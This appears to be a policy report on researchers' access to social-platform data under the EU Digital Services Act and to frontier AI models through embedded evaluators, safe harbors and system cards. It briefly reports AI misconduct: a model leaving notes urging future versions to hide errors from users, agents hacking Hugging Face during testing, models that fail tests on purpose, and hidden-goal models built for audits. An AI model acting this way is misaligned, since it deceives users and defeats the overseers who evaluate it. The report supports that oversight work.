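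The team applies through the Commission's online portal. Meta's European headquarters is in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on the application. The team can apply to it directly or through the Austrian regulator, which gives a preliminary view and passes the application on. All the researchers must show that they belong to a research organisation and declare that they have no commercial interest in the project. They must also disclose their funding, explain why they need each kind of data and how they will protect it, and promise to publish their results free of charge.

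The Irish regulator has 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide. It can take longer if it gives reasons and a new date. If it approves the application, it sends Meta an order, called a "reasoned request", that sets when access begins and ends and what form it will take, such as a clean room or a direct transfer of files.

The act gives Meta 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information. Business secrets can justify stricter conditions, but they do not automatically justify a refusal. The regulator then has 15 days to rule on the request.

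If Meta disagrees with the ruling, it has five working days to propose mediation, at its own expense. The regulator can decline. Otherwise the two sides have 20 working days to choose a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last up to 40 more. If they don't reach an agreement, the ruling stands.

Meta must tell the regulator within three working days of giving the team access to the data. It must also supply the documents needed to understand the data, such as codebooks and records of changes. It can't restrict standard software or make researchers delete data unless the reasoned request says so. The software rule improves on the early Content Library, where researchers could not load some of their usual programs.

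If every step takes as long as the rules normally allow, the dispute ends after about 33 weeks, or nearly eight months, and a court case would take longer. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a note by the Irish law firm Matheson, says that a platform may have to appeal as soon as it receives the request if it thinks the researcher is entitled to no data at all. The procedure could work well for a study of teenagers and dieting, but it is far too slow for checking a rumour about a polling station.

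The regulator publishes a summary of each request it sends to a platform, but it has to explain a refusal only to the applicant, so readers still can't see which proposed studies never happened. But a regulator has much less reason than Meta to reject a project that might embarrass Meta.

The Irish regulator issued guidance in February 2026. Some time later, Matheson wrote that the regulator had not yet ordered any platform to hand over data and had reportedly rejected one application. These early results may not mean much, because even a team that applied on the first day could not have expected a decision before late February.

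### The cases against Meta, TikTok and X

The Commission enforces the rules on public data itself. On 24 October 2025 it announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) that both companies had probably failed to give researchers adequate access. It objected to burdensome application procedures and to tools that often left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. Meta denied breaking the law, according to RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*.

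If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine each company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok*. Meta cut the Content Library's follower threshold from 1,000 to 100 less than three weeks after the announcement. The timing suggests that the pressure helped, though Meta may have planned the change earlier.

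In December 2025, X became the first company fined under the act. The Commission fined it €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. The reasoning became public the following month, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed and published a copy of what they called a "secret censorship decision" (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

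X had approved only 4.7 percent of researchers' requests. It rejected applicants who could not prove that they would use the data only to study systemic risks. The Commission replied that researchers do not have to prove this, as the German news site Netzpolitik reports in *Digital Services Act*. The Commission also treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay and said that eligible researchers may scrape public data without asking first. Other platforms now know roughly how the Commission will read the law, though a court could still disagree.

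In July 2026, the Commission accepted remedies that X had proposed. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists free access for eligible researchers, faster screening of applications and terms that no longer forbid these researchers from scraping. X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes and must then submit an outside audit. The board of national regulators had advised that the plan was insufficient, mainly because of the audit.

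Its doubts seem justified. X has promised "appropriate volumes of data" without saying what volumes are appropriate. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, worry that an auditor might check only that X has an application form and a revised contract. They also note that X changed auditors after an earlier audit under the act criticised it.

Samuel (2026) says in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* that the real test is for researchers to apply for access and record what happens. A public tracker of applications had recorded no case of X giving a researcher direct access. Reporting to the tracker is voluntary, but its record is consistent with the 4.7 percent approval rate.

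X is also contesting the fine. Elon Musk, X's parent X.AI Holdings and two of X's companies brought three cases before the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission read duties into Article 40(12) that the article does not contain, according to the official notice on EUR-Lex, *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). If the court agrees, X could probably drop some of its promises, and Meta and TikTok would have a stronger defence. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which had campaigned against Twitter's prices, has asked to take part in the case.

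### Suing X in Berlin

Researchers can also go to court themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit that studies elections, asked X for data on online debate before Hungary's 2026 elections, and X refused. On 17 February 2026, Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to provide access through its API, with no quota, until 30 June. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) gives the winning side's account of the case.

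The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue. German courts expect anyone seeking an urgent order to act within a month or two. The second time, the group set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused.

Even then, the first judge ruled that a German court could not hear the case. Claimants usually have to sue a company where it is established. For X that is Ireland, where lawsuits are expensive and the loser can face very high costs. The appeal court treated X's refusal as a civil wrong, which allowed the group to sue in Germany. It also rejected X's arguments that only individuals can be researchers and that the group was an activist organisation.

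Other German courts don't have to follow the ruling, though they often follow higher courts. The ruling gave the group only four and a half months of access, and a nonprofit that has to sue for each new project won't be able to monitor many elections.

### Who is still left out

Commercial newsrooms gain very little from the law. Only research organisations can get internal data. The rules for public data are looser, and the Commission has told X not to require researchers to hold an academic post or have an address in the EU. But researchers must still be independent of commercial interests, which a newspaper funded by subscriptions would find hard to prove.

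Researchers outside universities can also get worse terms. According to Entrena-Serrano and colleagues, TikTok makes them work in its own clean room, where it can watch everything they do, and its employees check the results of larger queries before releasing them. A group investigating TikTok would therefore have to let the company see its work in progress.

The "systemic risk" requirement excludes other projects. A linguist studying how slang spreads has no obvious claim to the data. The risk also has to be in the EU, so a study of how Facebook affected an election in Kenya would not qualify unless the researchers could show a connection with Europe.

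The act also does little for monitors who use a platform to check someone else, as the Middlebury students did when they used TikTok to study an army. These monitors still depend on what a platform shows the public or chooses to sell.

Britain and the United States are further behind. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to make rules that force platforms to share data with online safety researchers, but platforms don't have to share anything under the Act until ministers make those rules. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026), who works for a publicly funded taskforce on the subject, was still arguing for better access in September 2026. Her example is a settlement in which Meta agreed to new protections for American teenagers. The British government expects Meta to extend these protections to the UK, but without data, outsiders will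 find it hard to tell whether they work.

In the United States, senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023, but it did not become law either time. It would have required platforms to share data with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved.

### Collecting data without the platform's help

Researchers whom the law leaves out, or who don't trust what a platform gives them, can collect data in other ways.

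| Method | What it records | What it misses | Main cost | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data donation | The history in a user's own account | People unwilling to share; the content of posts deleted since | Recruiting donors | Privacy claims from other people named in the files |
| Browser panel | What volunteers see while browsing | Phone apps; people unwilling to install software | Recruiting volunteers and updating the software | Account bans and privacy claims |
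| Test accounts | What the platform sends to an account the researchers control | The habits of real users | Staff time | Account bans for breaking the platform's terms |
| Scraping | Public pages | Who saw a post; pages that require a login | Keeping the program working | Lawsuits for breach of contract |

Data donation relies on European privacy law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. A volunteer downloads this copy and gives it to researchers. The platform can hardly refuse, because the request comes from its own user. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues used such files for their audit of TikTok's API. A file usually lists the videos someone watched but does not contain them. By the time the researchers looked, roughly one video in ten had disappeared or become private, so they could not see what it showed.

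A browser panel avoids that loss because it copies posts as people see them. NYU's Ad Observatory worked this way until Facebook disabled its researchers' accounts. Panels can also run some experiments without the platform's cooperation. During the 2024 US election campaign, researchers led by Tiziano Piccardi used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. Those who saw fewer hostile posts about their political opponents felt about two points warmer towards those opponents on a 100-point scale. But the extension could only rearrange posts that X had already chosen to send.

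Small panels include few people with rare experiences. In the 2020 election study, only about 2.5 percent of Facebook users saw mostly untrustworthy sources in the political and social posts they got from pages and groups. A perfectly representative panel of 1,256 people would include about 31 such users, and a panel of 173 about four. Real panels probably include fewer, since people who distrust researchers are less likely to install their software.

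Test accounts require no volunteers. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, two researchers at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland ran one account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and another on TikTok before the 2025 German election. More than 200 hours of swiping covered over 4,000 posts. The researchers then looked for these posts in the data that Meta and TikTok offer to approved researchers, and found about half of the Instagram posts and three quarters of the TikTok ones.

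The Instagram result is out of date. Nearly all of the missing half of the posts came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, which Meta excluded for much of the study. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100 followers, which would exclude only about 2.5 percent of the posts. Stories and live streams are still missing entirely, because they usually disappear before they can reach the library.

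The problem is harder to fix on TikTok. By early March 2025, 23 percent of the videos had been deleted or were otherwise unavailable. About the same share was missing from the API, so disappearing videos probably explain most of the gap. Only 54 percent of political videos were still online, compared with 79 percent of the others. Many of the lost videos had been played more than 100,000 times. Anyone relying on the API alone would have missed a large part of what voters could have seen.

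The browser also receives information that approved researchers never get. Instagram sent it 236 data fields about a single post, while the library's API offered 100. Some of the missing fields seem to record whether Instagram had made a post less prominent or detected AI-generated content. The researchers inferred this from the fields' names because Meta does not explain them.

Two accounts set up to follow politics can show that TikTok recommended a video to a certain kind of user, but they cannot represent millions of people or show how many real users saw it. The researchers also acknowledge that collecting data this way raises questions under the platforms' research terms.

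Scraping can cover far more posts than a test account, but it cannot show what any particular user saw. It works best as a check on official data, as when Entrena-Serrano and colleagues found public videos that TikTok's API had left out. X's July promise slightly reduces the legal risk for eligible researchers. X will say that its contract does not forbid them to scrape, but it has not promised to stop blocking their scrapers.

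### Whether forced access endangers privacy

Privacy is an unconvincing reason to deny researchers access to public posts on X, although platforms often object that forced access would endanger their users' privacy. Marsh and Seiling point out that the access X offered researchers was equivalent to a plan it sold to anyone for $5,000 a month. Bekavac and Palmieri conclude that such data can't be too sensitive for vetted researchers. That seems right, although researchers who collect millions of posts still need to store them safely.

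A platform's internal record of everything a person watched could reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a secret love affair, and the platform does not need the person's consent to share it with vetted researchers. With data donation, people choose whether to share their own files.

The EU's safeguards are fairly strong on paper. Applicants have to justify the personal data they want and assess the risks to the people it describes. The regulator can consult privacy authorities and can require a clean room, in which each researcher has a separate login, sees only the approved data and leaves a record of every visit. Such a room would have made it much harder for Aleksandr Kogan to pass Facebook data to Cambridge Analytica. But the regulator may instead let a platform send the data to a university, whose security might be much worse than Meta's. Nobody can judge how well the safeguards work until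 regulators have approved a fair number of projects.

Regulators will also have to decide whether researchers may keep deleted posts. Researchers who must erase every post that disappears from a platform will lose much of the evidence about election lies and hate speech, but if they can keep everything, they will also keep posts that people had good personal reasons to take down. A regulator could let researchers keep posts that moderators removed and require them to erase posts that users deleted. Researchers would then need to know why each post disappeared, and neither Meta's nor TikTok's research tool provides that information.

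## Outside researchers' access to frontier AI models

Anyone can test how a chatbot answers, so outside researchers have an easier start with AI models than with Facebook's ranking system. But the most serious questions about frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, concern things customers never see: what a model can do with its safeguards off, how it behaves inside the company and what went wrong during its training. To answer them, researchers need help from the developer, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. In September 2026 the heads of both companies promised to let outside evaluators work there almost like employees. By December Anthropic had largely kept the promise for one group of evaluators, while OpenAI had agreed to something much narrower.

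### What each level of access can answer

Most outsiders have only black-box access, which means they can send a model inputs and read its outputs. They cannot see its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its internal activity or its training data. Developers can give them more access in several ways.

| Access | What an evaluator can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat or API | How the released product answers a request | What the model could do without its safeguards |
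| A version with fewer safeguards | Whether the model has a dangerous skill | How well the public safeguards block that skill |
| Fine-tuning, or extra training on chosen examples | Whether cheap retraining removes a refusal or brings out a skill | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Full written reasoning | Whether the model noticed a test or planned to deceive | Whether the reasoning reflects what produced the answer |
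| Weights and internal activity | Whether signs of a hidden trait appear inside the model | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Unreleased and internal models | Whether problems appear before the public gets the model | What happened in versions the company did not share |
| Company records and staff | Whether the company's monitoring works and how it handled warnings | Anything nobody recorded or mentioned |

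Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The public version refuses to answer, but this shows only that it refuses when the question is worded that way. To learn whether the model is able to answer, the evaluator needs a version that its developer has not trained to refuse. If that version also does badly, the evaluator has to read its reasoning to check that it wasn't failing on purpose.

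*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need to do more than send prompts and read the answers. Auditors limited to this will miss failures that nobody thought to test for, and can seldom tell what caused the failures they find. With access to the model's weights, they can calculate which changes to a prompt most increase the chance of a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see how the company had trained the model and what its own tests had found, so that they would know where to look for problems.

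Guessing works badly for rare faults. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n tests will catch it at least once is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has about a 10 percent chance of finding it, and needs about 30,000 tests for a 95 percent chance. A company with ten million logged conversations probably already has about a thousand examples of the fault.

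Anthropic ran a fairly direct test of the argument in March 2025. It trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and gave four teams three days to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. The sample was tiny, and the test cannot show whether the weights or the training data helped more. AuditBench, a larger benchmark from 2026, provided less support for looking inside the model. An AI system acting as the auditor examined 56 models with hidden behaviours and did best with tools that needed only prompts and answers.

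*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box tests as the necessary minimum, because they show how the system behaves, work on any model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with what Casper and colleagues say. Anyone with an account can prove that a fault exists by finding one bad answer, but an evaluator needs much more to show that a model does not have a fault.

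Outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, objects to this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Apollo adds that the danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model does not examine, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the embedded work itself, but its point about internal use seems right. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who received only the finished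 model would have had little reason to look for such notes.

### How developers limit testing

Terms of use usually forbid customers from bypassing a model's safeguards, but safety researchers have to try this to find out whether the safeguards work. The company can then close their accounts. Midjourney closed the artist Reid Southen's account after he showed that its image generator could reproduce frames from well-known films. Researchers who lose access to a closed model cannot scrape its outputs instead, because it produces them only in response to prompts.

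Some paying customers see only part of a model's output. OpenAI's reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, but the public gets only a summary. This makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on the notes, and for researchers to check whether the notes describe a task as a possible test. Evaluators with a special agreement can get the full text. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic and others for years. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning.

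Developers also withdraw models that researchers have already studied. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it, so researchers who had published results on the model could no longer repeat their tests. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public. Preserving the weights prevents permanent loss, but researchers can use a stored model only if Anthropic lets them run it.

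The most capable models may never reach ordinary researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking capabilities, only to selected organisations, mainly so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. That was a sensible precaution, but most academics could not check Anthropic's claims about the model.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that outside evaluators with early access still typically get days rather than weeks to test a model, and often cannot verify the information they are given about it. It also notes that some recent evaluations lasted longer and included access to the model's reasoning.

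A developer can also review what evaluators write. When METR reported on GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, so readers could at least take the review into account. Readers often know less about Google DeepMind's outside assessments, because the company mentions them without naming who did them, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

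### The safe harbor proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers for two promises. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the usual rules for reporting security holes. A technical safe harbor would keep developers from closing these researchers' accounts.

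The legal promise resembles one that Alex Abdo and colleagues at the Knight First Amendment Institute proposed for research on social media. The institute had already asked Facebook for a safe harbor. AI researchers need the technical promise even more, since they can do almost nothing without an account.

Meta and Anthropic had reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher acted in good faith. The most important condition for Longpre and colleagues was that companies no longer have sole discretion over this decision. Otherwise, a company could promise not to punish honest research and then call any embarrassing research dishonest. Developers reasonably worry that a criminal caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring researchers to follow disclosure rules, which a criminal would find hard to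 do convincingly.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a system for reporting flaws. Researchers would fill in a standard report, much as they do for ordinary software. Developers would accept reports about all kinds of flaws and offer a safe harbor to the people who sent them. A shared service would pass each report to every company it might concern, because a trick that defeats one model often works on others.

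Developers have adopted parts of this. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered rewards of up to $25,000 to testers who found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many questions. But the companies chose the participants and limited the programmes to a few dangers, mainly biological and other weapons. The programmes offered nothing to a researcher who found, for example, that a model gave worse advice to poor people.

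### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI let two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

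OpenAI first invited the team for two days at the end of July. In its first report, METR raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, so the company invited the team back for two days in early August. In its second report, METR said the data was incomplete, and OpenAI arranged a third visit and supplied a fuller set. The team got six days instead of two largely because it kept pointing out what was missing.

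The three investigators received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. To read them all on site, each would have had to get through about 72 very long transcripts a day. Instead, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR warns were often unreliable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) emphasises this weakness. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but METR's own report supports the criticism.

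OpenAI also decided that the team could examine events from 26 June to 13 July, but not earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry or its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore explain much of what the agents had done, but could not judge how well the company had responded.

METR took no payment but used free API credits that it valued at roughly $400,000. Few university groups could have bought that much computing. The agreement allowed METR to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR's private report contained more than a hundred excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI let METR publish thirty of them. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

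METR also admits in the report that it wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced some of its decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Academics who depend on platform data seldom admit to such pressure in print.

The UK's AI Security Institute is in a stronger position in one respect because, as a publicly funded government body, it needs neither donors nor a developer's credits. In Future of Life Institute (2025), a set of company survey answers, OpenAI said it had worked with the British institute, its American counterpart, METR and Apollo. It also said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the two government institutes as examples of evaluators with deeper access than most. But British law does not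 oblige a developer to hand over a model. OpenAI also said in the survey that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which gives it considerable discretion over what to include.

### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord on using outside auditors or evaluators.

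Negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its published principles for assessors, also asked for time to fix problems before publication.

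Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can still require narrow redactions. METR may question these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

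OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in models' internal activity.

| Assessment | Time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
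| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | About 11 weeks | Internal data, a private risk report and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Continuing | Much like Anthropic's risk staff, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Narrow redactions, open to public challenge |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Agreed models, code, training results and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
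| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A few models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and records | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's arrangement does not yet meet Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI admitted that METR's study of model behaviour would be narrower than METR had proposed, though METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that OpenAI's announcement tied the programme to the White House accord and left out Altman's stronger pledge.

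OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, so the pilot may be a first step. But the two sides have not settled the details, and nothing obliges OpenAI to agree to them.

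The most worrying rules govern Apollo's contact with OpenAI's staff. Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and it can suggest others. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. If an approved engineer mentions, for example, that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, adds that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what to ask about.

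OpenAI has some reason for caution, since informal conversations can include errors or reveal trade secrets. But the list protects the company from honest evaluators as well as careless ones. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and outsiders cannot tell who is right. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties, which would make even the approved interviews less useful.

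### What METR could publish about Anthropic

On 5 November METR published two reports based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data. The work began before the September pledge, under older terms. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

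Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that explaining exactly what was speeding up the research would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a real danger if faster development is itself a risk. But he also called the information commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. Readers cannot tell how many of the redactions served each purpose.

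The second report shows that an evaluator can disagree with its host under these terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this, which suggests that the company did not want only praise.

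### Who pays the evaluators

Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and refuses payment from the companies it evaluates, though it accepts free use of their models. Transluce is also taking no money for its OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Refusing payment keeps fees from influencing the findings, but it means only groups with generous donors can do the work.

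Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will also evaluate Anthropic's models, but under a different arrangement. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with significant other business with a developer should serve as its embedded evaluator. Accenture has staff and experience that small nonprofits lack, but a critical report could cost it much more than the evaluation fee.

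Goodfire's role at OpenAI is also closer to consulting than auditing. It will help find and fix problems during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make models safer, but it gives the public little independent information about them.

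### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, but developers can do this themselves. The act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

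The act's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, requires more of signatories. They agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators before release, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable after a proper search. After release, they must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate by legal or technical means against evaluators who follow certain rules, a promise very close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues wanted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

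The code requires "appropriate" or "adequate" access, which leaves much to interpretation. To make this more exact, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes three levels of access and matches them to the code's own terms, from current best practice to more innovative methods. With an agreed scale, evaluators could point to a missing item instead of arguing about whether their access was adequate.

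American states have so far relied more on disclosure. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to use any. A company that used none could comply by saying so. The White House accord is broader because it covers auditors and evaluators directly, but it is voluntary, so an evaluator who gets poor access under it has nowhere to complain.

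### Which limits security and secrecy justify

A thief could steal a model's weights from a researcher who downloaded them, and would then have the whole model and could remove its safeguards. This is a strong reason not to send weights to dozens of universities, but evaluators could still work on the company's own computers, where OpenAI is putting Transluce's staff and where Casper and colleagues suggested placing auditors. The same arrangement suits models with fewer safeguards, which could give dangerous help to anyone who used them.

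Trade secrets are harder to protect in this way, because an evaluator can remember a training method after leaving the building. Confidentiality agreements and limits on working for a competitor afterwards partly address this. But an evaluator sometimes needs the same information that competitors want in order to judge a risk. If an evaluator says that a model is safe because of a new training technique, readers cannot assess the claim without knowing the technique.

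A developer could let a second evaluator, whom it did not choose, see the same unredacted evidence and publish whether it agrees with the first. No secrets would have to leave the company, and readers would not depend on a single team. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is a partial step towards this, because the full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of the company's management, but it is still part of OpenAI's structure, and the public will not see the full report.

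Tiered access makes sense for these reasons. Thousands of researchers could test released models under a safe harbor, fewer vetted groups could use versions with fewer safeguards, and a few embedded teams could see the company's records. Anthropic's three tiers partly follow this pattern, but they also limit publication in a way that security does not obviously explain. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in an Anthropic risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. METR can publish without approval, although it knows far more of Anthropic's secrets. Details about weapons could justify careful redaction of SecureBio's review, but they do not justify a general power to block its publication. Anthropic says the partnership is at an early stage and that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to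 publish.

The developer also decides who gets which tier of access. An evaluator it has never invited cannot appeal, and the resulting research may suffer from the same selection bias as studies of social platforms. If a regulator or an independent body decided who got access, as national regulators now do for internal platform data in the EU, a developer could still protect its secrets but could not exclude a competent critic just because it expected a bad report.

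## What AI developers disclose and what outsiders can estimate

Researchers without inside access to a developer have to rely on what the companies publish. For most frontier models, the main source is the developer's system card. A card usually describes the training data in a few paragraphs. The developer then reports whether the model could help someone build a weapon or hack a network, how it handles harmful requests, whether it deceives people, and how well it does ordinary work such as coding. Some cards are very long. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, has more than 200 pages.

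### What it takes to check a score

If a developer reports that its model solved a difficult hacking task, an outsider who wants to repeat the test needs to know which version of the model the developer used. Companies save many versions during training, and some have no safeguards. The outsider also needs to know whether the developer had switched on filters outside the model, since these can block an answer that the model would have given.

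The number of attempts matters just as much. A model that solves a task 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A developer could honestly say either that the model usually fails at the task or that it can do it.

Averages can hide the result a monitor most needs. If a model refuses every harmful request in 19 categories and none in the twentieth, its average refusal rate across the categories is 95 percent. Only the results for each category would show that the model complies with every harmful request in one of them.

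Developers have better reasons for withholding the test questions. Questions about weapons can be dangerous in themselves, and a model that trains on published questions may score well without having become more capable. But outsiders who haven't seen the questions can't tell whether they were too easy.

### The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks many requests about biology and hacking. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted users can use it directly. Anthropic states which form it tested in each section and used the final version unless it notes otherwise. Readers therefore learn more about the version and safeguards than they would from a score alone, but Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

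Outsiders can repeat many ordinary capability tests. Anthropic reports Fable 5.1's scores on public benchmarks, and anyone who can pay for the computing can run the ones with published questions. Anthropic also publishes the blocklist it used for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, presumably so that other testers can keep the model away from the same web pages. Independent testers routinely run such tests. Artificial Analysis, for example, gave the next version, Fable 5.2, the top score of 65 on its own index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

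Comparisons with older products are harder for outsiders to repeat. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at its launch in June. An outsider can measure how often Fable 5.1 blocks harmless requests, but can no longer test Fable 5 as it was in June.

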